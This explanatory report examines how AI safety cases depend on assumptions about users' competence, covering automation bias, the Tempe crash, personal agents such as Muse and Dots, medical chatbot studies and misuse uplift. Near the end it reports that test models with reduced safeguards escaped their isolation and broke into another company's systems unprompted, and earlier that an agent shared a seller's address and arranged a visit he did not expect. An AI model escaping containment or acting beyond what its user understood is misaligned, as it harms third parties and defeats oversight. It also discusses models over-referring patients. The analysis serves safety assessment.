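| Mechanism | What happens | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | Engineers look for the kinds of hazard that are in the draft. | 0.8 |
| Attention allocation | They spend most of their time checking the draft and little looking for omissions. | 0.3 |
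| Confidence asymmetry | They doubt a hazard they have found if the AI did not list it, and may drop it. | 0.7 |
| Time compression | Managers shorten the schedule because the AI wrote the draft in minutes. | 0.6 |

How many of these mechanisms apply depends on how the engineers and the AI divide the work. Siddique compares four arrangements, assuming that an engineer alone would find 85% of the hazards and the AI alone 65%:

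| Arrangement | Who does what | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | The AI writes a draft and an engineer reviews it. | 68% |
| Independent analysis | Engineers and the AI work separately, then a lead analyst combines the results. | 88% |
| Tool augmentation | Engineers do the analysis, and the AI helps with formatting and cross-references. | 84% |
| Human-initiated exploration | An engineer does an analysis first, then asks the AI what is missing. | 90% |

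A simple example reproduces the result for serial dependency. Suppose there are 100 hazards and the AI finds 65. An engineer working independently would find 85% of the 35 it missed, or about 30. But the four mechanisms leave the reviewer with only 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 10%, of that ability, so the reviewer finds about three. The total is 68, which is 17 fewer than the 85 the engineer would have found alone.

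For one reviewer, the general formula is:

**share of hazards found = a + (1 − a)·s·h**

Here *a* is the share the AI finds, *h* is the share an engineer would find alone, and *s* is the share of the engineer's ability that remains during the review. With the values above, the review does at least as well as the engineer alone only if *s* is about 67% or more. If the four mechanisms were equally strong, each could remove no more than about 9% of the reviewer's ability. Alternatively, *s* could stay at 10% if the AI found about 84% of the hazards by itself. (Siddique's paper gives this threshold as 74%, but its own formula gives 84%.)

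The formula follows from its assumptions, but Siddique chose the values for the four mechanisms as plausible illustrations and asks researchers to measure the real ones. Some of the assumptions probably make serial dependency look too bad. For example, an engineer with 30% of the usual time to search would probably find more than 30% of the usual hazards, because the obvious ones come first. Another assumption makes it look too good, because the hazards that the AI misses may also be harder for people to find.

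The comparison between arrangements is also uneven, because the 88% for independent analysis comes from three engineers working alongside the AI, while the 68% for serial dependency comes from one reviewer. With three reviewers, the formula for serial dependency gives about 73%.

Some related effects have been easier to measure. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. In the dermatology study, people deferred more to answers they saw first. Both findings make the theory more plausible, but neither study measured how many hazards safety engineers overlook.

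Even without reliable numbers, the theory shows a weakness in a common kind of assurance evidence, a company's statement that a qualified engineer reviewed the hazard analysis. If the engineer used to write the analysis and now approves an AI's draft, their qualifications are the same but they may contribute much less. The developers of HaGen, the hazard tool described earlier, rely on this kind of expert review.

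Siddique points out that the finished tables can look identical, and recommends that assessors ask which arrangement the team used and where each hazard came from. The number of final hazards that the engineers added themselves is a useful sign. If it falls from 20 per project to one, the AI may have improved, or the engineers may have stopped looking. The company could find out which by asking an engineer who has not seen the draft to analyse part of the system.

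### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system and take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator's driving licence, experience and knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash.

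| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looked down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg. It first classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist. |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent. Its design ruled out emergency braking that could only lessen the impact, and relied on the operator to take control. |
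| About 1 second | The operator looked up. |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer left. |

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor automation less closely because they have come to trust it. The vehicle had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an established test route.

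Uber had also changed the operator's job by cutting the crew of each vehicle from two people to one less than five months before the crash (Fortune, 2019). A tablet in the vehicle had made the system easier to monitor, but the NTSB found that removing the second person increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard. The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking were switched off while Uber's system was driving. The safety argument therefore relied heavily on one person continuing to pay attention.

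Uber could have checked this assumption, because a camera in each vehicle recorded the operator. The NTSB found that the company rarely reviewed the footage. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Regular reviews of the footage could have shown how often operators looked at their phones, which cannot be determined from one crash.

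After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the vehicles, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's safety systems on. These changes would help even if the operators learned nothing new about the automation.

### Software updates

An update can make an AI system more accurate but its users less able to catch its errors. In the imaginary clinics, the AI makes 200 errors a year and specialists miss 5% of them, or ten. Suppose an update removes 150 of these errors but introduces 50 of a new kind, of which the specialists miss 40%. The AI now makes 100 errors a year, but the specialists miss two or three of the remaining old errors and 20 of the new ones, so missed errors rise from ten to about 22.

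The users' knowledge may be correct for the old version but misleading for the new one, as the Kegworth pilots' knowledge of smoke was. The most obvious sign is that the version in use differs from the one in the training records. The developer should also compare the kinds of error the two versions make, since a higher overall accuracy score could hide new kinds of error.

The clinics could limit the risk by giving the new version to a few specialists and planting its new errors among their cases before everyone else receives it. EASA similarly recommends that organisations adopting AI for aviation training have an overlapping period in which to confirm that the system performs safely and appropriately.

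### Indicators and triggers for review

In *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) expect some assumptions behind a safety case to become false during operation. They propose a process that designers or evaluators can repeat throughout a system's life. It uses two tools, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram, to examine how the design helps people anticipate events and stay in control in various scenarios. The evaluators also document the context in which each assumption holds. They repeat the assessment on a schedule to update the evidence, and at other times to detect signs that the safety case needs revision.

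The two kinds of review catch different problems. A yearly review could find that pilots' skills have slowly declined, but an update released the next day would go unexamined for almost a year unless its release triggered another review.

EASA's continuous safety assessment adds numerical limits. Under Objective SA-02, the applicant identifies which data to record to detect declining safety margins and check that its design assumptions still hold. Under SA-03, it sets metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for this purpose. The data should cover near misses as well as accidents and help the applicant find causes and trigger corrective action. EASA expects applicants to update the original safety analysis with operational data.

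EASA's named example of a design assumption is the range of conditions for which a company designs the AI, not the competence of the users. Its wording is broad enough for both, however, and a company could apply the same method to the user description that it writes under CO-01. For the landing assistant, the entries might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Assumption about the pilots | Indicator | Trigger for review |
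|---|---|---|
| They belong to the group in the assurance case | Flights by pilots outside that group | One flight |
| Their course covers the assistant's failures | Reported errors that match no exercise | Two in a month |
| They miss 5% of misplaced outlines | Misses among 60 planted errors each quarter | Seven misses |
| They judge each recommendation | Typical time taken to accept one | A fall of one third |
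| They trained on the current software | Version number in the training record | Any difference |

To see how the third trigger would work, suppose that each of 60 pilots faces one planted error per quarter. If the true miss probability is still 5%, seven or more misses will occur by chance in about 3% of quarters. If it has risen to 15%, the airline has about an 80% chance of noticing in any one quarter, but if it has risen only to 10%, the chance is about 40%. A lower trigger would catch more real declines but also cause more unnecessary reviews.

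Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in the decisions they accept. This is easy because most systems can record those decisions, but the overall acceptance rate is a weak indicator when the AI is usually right. Suppose that specialists in the imaginary clinics miss 5% of the AI's errors and wrongly override one correct output in 1,000. They accept 98.0% of all outputs. If they began to miss 40% of the errors, the number of missed errors would rise from ten to 80, but the acceptance rate would rise only to 98.7%. A more accurate AI would also raise the acceptance rate, so the clinics would need to plant errors to tell whether the AI had improved or the specialists had become less careful.

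The assurance case should also name someone who will receive the data and has the power to act on it, and state what happens to the system during the review. Otherwise the airline could spend six months investigating why its pilots miss errors while the pilots keep using the automatic mode.

### Choosing a response

Restricting access is often the quickest response. If generalists start using a system that the developer tested only on specialists, the hospital can block their accounts the same day. It could restore access later if the generalists pass a test with planted errors. This causes little disruption when enough specialists are available, but a hospital that gave generalists access because it had no specialists would have to stop using the system.

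The least experienced users are not always the right group to restrict. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving trainees and early-career doctors priority for the colonoscopy AI, because only the less experienced group found more polyps with it. The recommendation is based on this benefit, so a hospital would still have to check how well those doctors cope when the AI is wrong.

Retraining suits users who lack knowledge or practice that a course can provide. Pilots who have never seen the assistant outline a taxiway can practise in a simulator. The airline should then repeat the original test rather than rely on attendance records.

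Reducing the AI's authority returns more decisions to people. For example, the airline could disable the landing assistant's automatic mode but keep its recommendations. This removes some dangerous actions and gives the pilots more practice, but it relies on manual skills that may have faded while the automatic mode was in use. The airline should check those skills before it makes the change, or have an instructor fly with the crews at first.

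If none of these responses restores the evidence, the developer should withdraw the claim, and users should stop doing anything that depended on it. The developer might still be able to support a narrower claim, such as that the landing assistant is safe as a training aid in a simulator.

More training cannot fix an assurance argument if the users already know what to do. The Tempe operator understood the system. The main problem was attention, which another lesson about the system's limits would not have addressed. Training also cannot help when users get no information that would reveal an error, or have too little time to respond. Uber's system determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

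Skills can also fade faster than an employer can provide practice. If pilots fall below the required standard 60 days after each simulator session, and the airline can offer a session only every 180 days, they will be below the standard two-thirds of the time. The airline would need to provide more frequent practice or use a system that depends less on the skill, because longer sessions might not solve the problem.

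Changing the machine may be the only adequate fix. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started to brake more than four seconds before the impact. The operator was still looking at the phone at that point.

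## Safety claims for general-purpose AI with unknown users

Uber knew who its operators were and could retrain them, watch them or put a second person in the car. A company that sells a chatbot or an agent to the public can do very little of this. Its customers need no licence or training, and no employer decides who uses the system. The task also varies. The same subscriber may ask for help with a birthday present and later ask about chest pain, and be a good judge of only the first answer.

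The remaining user description is mostly a list of who may sign up. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026 for people aged 18 and over (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). OpenAI introduced its own agents, called Dots, three weeks later, and Fortune reported that subscribers paying $20 a month could use them from 2 December. A payment feature that lets Dots complete purchases started with a limited number of US ChatGPT Pro subscribers who were at least 18 and had a US-issued card (Slashdot, 2026, *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You*). These conditions show that a user is an adult who can pay. If that user were described in the same way as the landing assistant's monitoring pilot, the conditions would partly fill the qualification row and leave the rows for training, knowledge, skill and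 recent practice empty.

### Subscribers as supervisors

Both companies nevertheless have the subscriber supervise the agent. Muse can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate. Dots can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The controls in the table come from GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), Faisal's *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK* (2026) and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). The last column is inferred from the tasks.

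| What the agent does | What the company leaves to the user | What the user has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Muse buys something | Approve each purchase, even if the shop is connected and the card is saved | The item, the seller and the delivery date |
| Muse handles email | Give separate permissions to read and to send, and approve a message before it goes | Which messages Muse may see, and whether the reply is correct |
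| Muse works while the app is closed | Read the activity log, watch the browser session, take over or stop the task | Remembering that the task is still running |
| A dot pursues a goal | Define what it may do on its own, and add custom rules | Foreseeing which actions need a rule |

An ordinary shopper can supervise the purchase about as well as anyone. GeekRadar points out that an order for the wrong shoe size can still show a plausible total, and the shopper is the person best placed to notice the mistake. The last row is much harder because the user has to anticipate what an unfamiliar system might do.

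In late September, Matt Robb was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace when Meta's AI agent, Muse, negotiated a price with a buyer, gave out his address and arranged a pickup without him realising that anyone was coming, according to *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026). Robb was out, and the buyer left after waiting about 20 minutes. At the time it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions, and Meta was investigating. *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Robb later said a standing setting for Marketplace messages had let Muse make the arrangement. He had expected Muse to ask again before anybody visited.

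If that account is right, Robb kept his authority throughout and had already used it to grant a permission without knowing how far it went. The competence he needed was knowing that permission to answer messages could include permission to invite a stranger to his building. A course on how language models work would not have helped him, and the rule about approving each purchase would not have applied because he was selling. A company could easily test for this competence by showing new subscribers the permission screen and asking which of ten actions the agent may now take without asking.

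Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta's staff gave the agent their inboxes and calendars and let it run unattended, "which didn't always work out as planned". If the people who built Muse could not always foresee what it would do, subscribers are unlikely to do better. Some advice for users comes from outside Meta and OpenAI. The UK's data protection regulator issued advice on the day Muse launched there, according to KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch* (2026), and Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* suggests instructions that subscribers can give Dot. Neither company can assume in a safety case that its users have read this advice.

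Users once had to supervise agents more closely. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, from January 2025, described a browser agent that was meant to ask before submitting an order or sending an email. It required the user to watch closely on email and financial sites, and it was trained to decline banking transactions. Users cannot closely watch an agent that works while the app is closed, so safety now depends more on approvals and rules set in advance. According to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, that 2025 product could in some cases carry on even if it asked for input and the user did not reply.

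### How much an approval is worth

Anthropic has published figures on approvals in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software company Unless, reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. It also reports that human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%.

The 97% is weak evidence when most commands are harmless. The other two figures are more worrying. In the error formula, the miss probability was about 86% for people and 11% for the automated check. If a person reviewed everything the automated check let through, and the two failed independently, the combined miss probability would be about 9.5%, which is 1.5 percentage points lower than with the automated check alone.

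Anthropic published the figures on human review when it made the automatic mode the default, and a low score for people supports that decision. It is therefore doubtful that Anthropic was, as *Unless* claims, the company least likely to have a commercial reason to make human review look bad. The figures also don't transfer directly to shoppers, who can judge a pair of shoes more easily than most people can judge a command. But an agent that debugs a subscriber's computer will also propose commands, and the subscriber may not be a programmer.

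### The public and medical chatbots

Users of a general-purpose system check its output and also decide what to tell it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They gave 1,298 UK adults written descriptions of everyday medical situations and asked what care the patient needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

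The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
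|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs. If about a third of the chatbot users' answers included a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's did.

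A relevant condition came up in only about 69% of the chatbot users' conversations, partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

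The rest of the loss came when users chose among the suggestions. The models offered 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were little better than random picks from the suggestions.

The AI's error rate *e* therefore depends partly on the user, although the error formula used earlier treated it as a property of the software. If an error means that no relevant condition comes up, the rate is about 5% for the models alone and 31% when members of the public describe the symptoms. Users then dropped about half of the relevant suggestions they did receive. A company that measured *e* with complete, well-written cases and then estimated how well users check the answers would still leave out the increase in *e* that occurs before users have an answer to check.

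### Why tests of the model alone failed to predict this

A medical exam question contains all the information needed to answer it. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 such questions about conditions that matched their scenarios, and the models generally reached the 60% pass mark for people. Across models and scenarios, these scores were largely uncorrelated with the scores of people using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The models' results on the scenarios without users were also a poor guide to how they ranked with users. Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming conditions alone but had the highest rate in conversation, though the differences in conversation are small enough to be due to chance.

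Simulated patients were a poor substitute for real people. When GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to which scenarios real people found hard, so a developer could not have relied on them to find the riskiest scenarios.

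The experiment ran from August to October 2024 on models that are now very old. Better medical knowledge can't have closed much of the gap in naming conditions, because the models already named a relevant one nearly every time. A newer model might close it by questioning the user as a doctor would. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether benchmark gains will benefit real users. The participants were also imagining their illness, and were paid £2.25. People with real symptoms can answer questions that a written scenario does not cover, but they may also be frightened.

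Two newer studies deliberately included wrong AI answers. In the dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, explanations made lay people less accurate when the AI was wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 licensed physicians, who each answered 16 questions without knowing in advance that the model's answer or its citations would sometimes be incorrect. They became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they should not have. Bean's participants had mostly the opposite problem of not taking up correct suggestions. Neither study repeats the Oxford experiment with current models and the public, which is the test that the maker of a health chatbot would need.

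### When skilled users are the danger

In every case discussed so far, a safety claim weakened when users were less competent than assumed. AI companies also claim that a model gives little help to people who want to cause serious harm, and this claim can fail when users are more competent than assumed.

Suppose a harmful project has three parts and succeeds only if all three do. In this invented example, a novice has a 10% chance of completing each part. A skilled person has a 90% chance on the first two and a 10% chance on the third. A model raises anyone's chance on the third part to 90%.

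| | Success without the model | Success with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.8 points |
| Skilled person | 8.1% | 72.9% | 64.8 points |

Novices and skilled people both become nine times as likely to succeed, but a company that tested only novices would see almost nobody finish and might conclude that the model is harmless. A company can't study only experts either, because novices would account for most of the additional successes if there were more than 81 malicious novices for every malicious skilled person.

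The companies' safety frameworks describe their assumed users. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, sets its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk at meaningful help to novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Its "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, help that lets an expert develop a new kind of threat. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, used people with an undergraduate science degree as an example for one threshold and moderately resourced state programmes for a higher one. These are assumed users in the same sense as EASA's, and the descriptions are about as vague as "trained operator", since a retired technician and a second-year student could both have a basic technical background.

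A randomised trial by the research group Active Site, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), tested the novice assumption in a real laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience biology tasks that stood in for more dangerous work. About half could use language models, and the others had only ordinary internet resources. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference well within chance. The group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers estimated from pooled results that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were also compatible with the models reducing the likelihood of success or more than doubling it.

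The result is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but it provides little evidence about other users. As in Bean's experiment, people got less out of a model than its knowledge would suggest. That gap is a problem for a health chatbot, but it supports a claim that the risk of misuse is low. A company should not rely on the gap to prevent misuse, because more skilled users may know what to ask, and design changes that help patients explain their symptoms could also help malicious users explain what they want.

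Agents weaken the novice assumption further, since they do work that the user would otherwise need skill to do. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, "without a person guiding each step". Since this hardly depends on the user, arguing that attackers lack the skill to use the model would support the safety claim very little, and the claim has to rest on safeguards and on who gets access.

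A general-purpose model therefore needs at least two user descriptions, one of the least capable person who will rely on its advice and one of the most capable person who might misuse it. The laboratories are only beginning to write safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard. Its guidelines cover training runs, where the relevant people are OpenAI's own staff.

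### Designing for the least skilled user

One response is to assume almost nothing about the user and make the product safe anyway. Parts of Muse work this way, with protections that don't require the subscriber to understand security. Sheasha describes a system designed on the assumption that the agent may be under attack. The agent never receives the user's real passwords, and everything it sends externally passes through a separate component called Sentinel, which it cannot override. Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, describes Sentinel as a check that Muse is not doing things the user hasn't approved. GeekRadar reports that on one payment route, the agent gets a virtual card limited to the approved purchase.

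These measures protect against errors that a machine can recognise. They cannot verify the user's shoe size or whether Robb would be at home. Sentinel could also correctly enforce a permission that the user had misunderstood.

The usual way to cover the remaining errors is to ask the user more often, which makes the user less likely to read each question properly. AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026) proposes asking only about actions that are both irreversible and high-stakes. The agent would carry out reversible actions with an undo button or list them in a digest, and fixed rules would decide irreversible, low-stakes actions. This seems sensible, but somebody has to sort the actions correctly. For example, a reply to a buyer may look low-stakes but contain a home address, which can't be taken back once the buyer has read it.

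This approach makes systems less useful to competent users. An agent that refuses banking transactions cannot help an accountant who could easily check them. In medicine, the cautious answer is to see a doctor, and Bean and colleagues warn that developers may have an incentive to build models that send too many people to clinics and emergency departments. They found no significant evidence of this in their experiment, where people tended to underestimate how urgent their condition was. A chatbot that always advised calling an ambulance would be safe for the least skilled user, but the extra calls would soon make the ambulance service less safe for everyone.

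### Restricting capabilities to vetted users

A company can also restrict its most dangerous capabilities to people it has checked. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 to do this for security work. Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team. The argument for such programmes is strong in cybersecurity because the people who repair security flaws need much the same capabilities as the people who exploit them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief "defender's window" and argues for getting advanced AI to defenders before offensive capabilities spread.

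Some legitimate users can't easily prove that they are legitimate, such as a volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of free software or the only IT worker at a small hospital. They are left with weaker tools than a bank has, though they face the same attackers.

Vetting can also fail, and its failures matter more because of whom it selects. A programme that admits 10,000 people and is wrong about one in a thousand admits ten who shouldn't be there. If the programme requires professional experience, those ten will resemble the skilled person in the table above, whose chance of success rises most. An honest member can lose a password, and access granted to a team extends to anyone who joins it later. When other companies build products on a model, the supplier may not be able to tell their users apart. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that developers send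 an identifier for each user, and the identifier does not indicate the user's skill.

An identity check is no evidence of competence, and even a professional licence is limited evidence, since all 46 physicians in the study of false reliance had one. A trusted user also does not guarantee that an agent will behave safely. During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had instructed them to target it. The users were OpenAI's own evaluators, and an access programme is unlikely to find people with much better credentials.

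### Inferring expertise from the conversation

The remaining possibility is for the model to infer from the conversation who the user is. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows some of this. For example, Claude may give more latitude to someone asking about maximum medication doses if there is good evidence that the person is a doctor, while bearing in mind that people pose as doctors to get around its limits. The constitution also recommends imagining the full range of people who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best policy for all of them. Under this approach, Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to do harm.

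Claude's attempt to imagine the full range of people who might send a message is much like the hypothetical clinics' calculation for a mix of specialists and generalists, except that Claude has to guess the mix, which the clinics could look up.

When experts are rare, even a model that classifies most users correctly can mistake many non-experts for experts. Suppose 10,000 people ask a question about doses, and 5% of them are health professionals. If a model recognises 90% of the professionals and mistakes 5% of the others for professionals, it will treat 450 professionals and 475 other people as experts, so more than half of those who get the answer meant for experts will not be experts. Better recognition would help, but Bean's transcripts suggest that a model would have little evidence to work with, since people often left out even important symptoms.

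Mistakes in judging a user's expertise from the conversation are also systematic. A nurse writing in a second language may look like a novice, and a patient who has spent a week reading about a rare disease may look like a specialist. People who want to misuse the model have a reason to sound professional, and those with real expertise will do so most convincingly. For a claim about misuse, signs of expertise could therefore justify more caution as easily as less.

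Inferring a user's expertise is more useful where a mistake would do little harm. A model can use the inference to choose its vocabulary or decide which follow-up questions to ask, and asking about a symptom the user hasn't mentioned helps whoever the user is. A nurse loses a few seconds if the model takes them for a layperson and explains a familiar term. But if the model takes a layperson for a nurse and leaves out the warning about the maximum dose, the layperson may not know that anything is missing.
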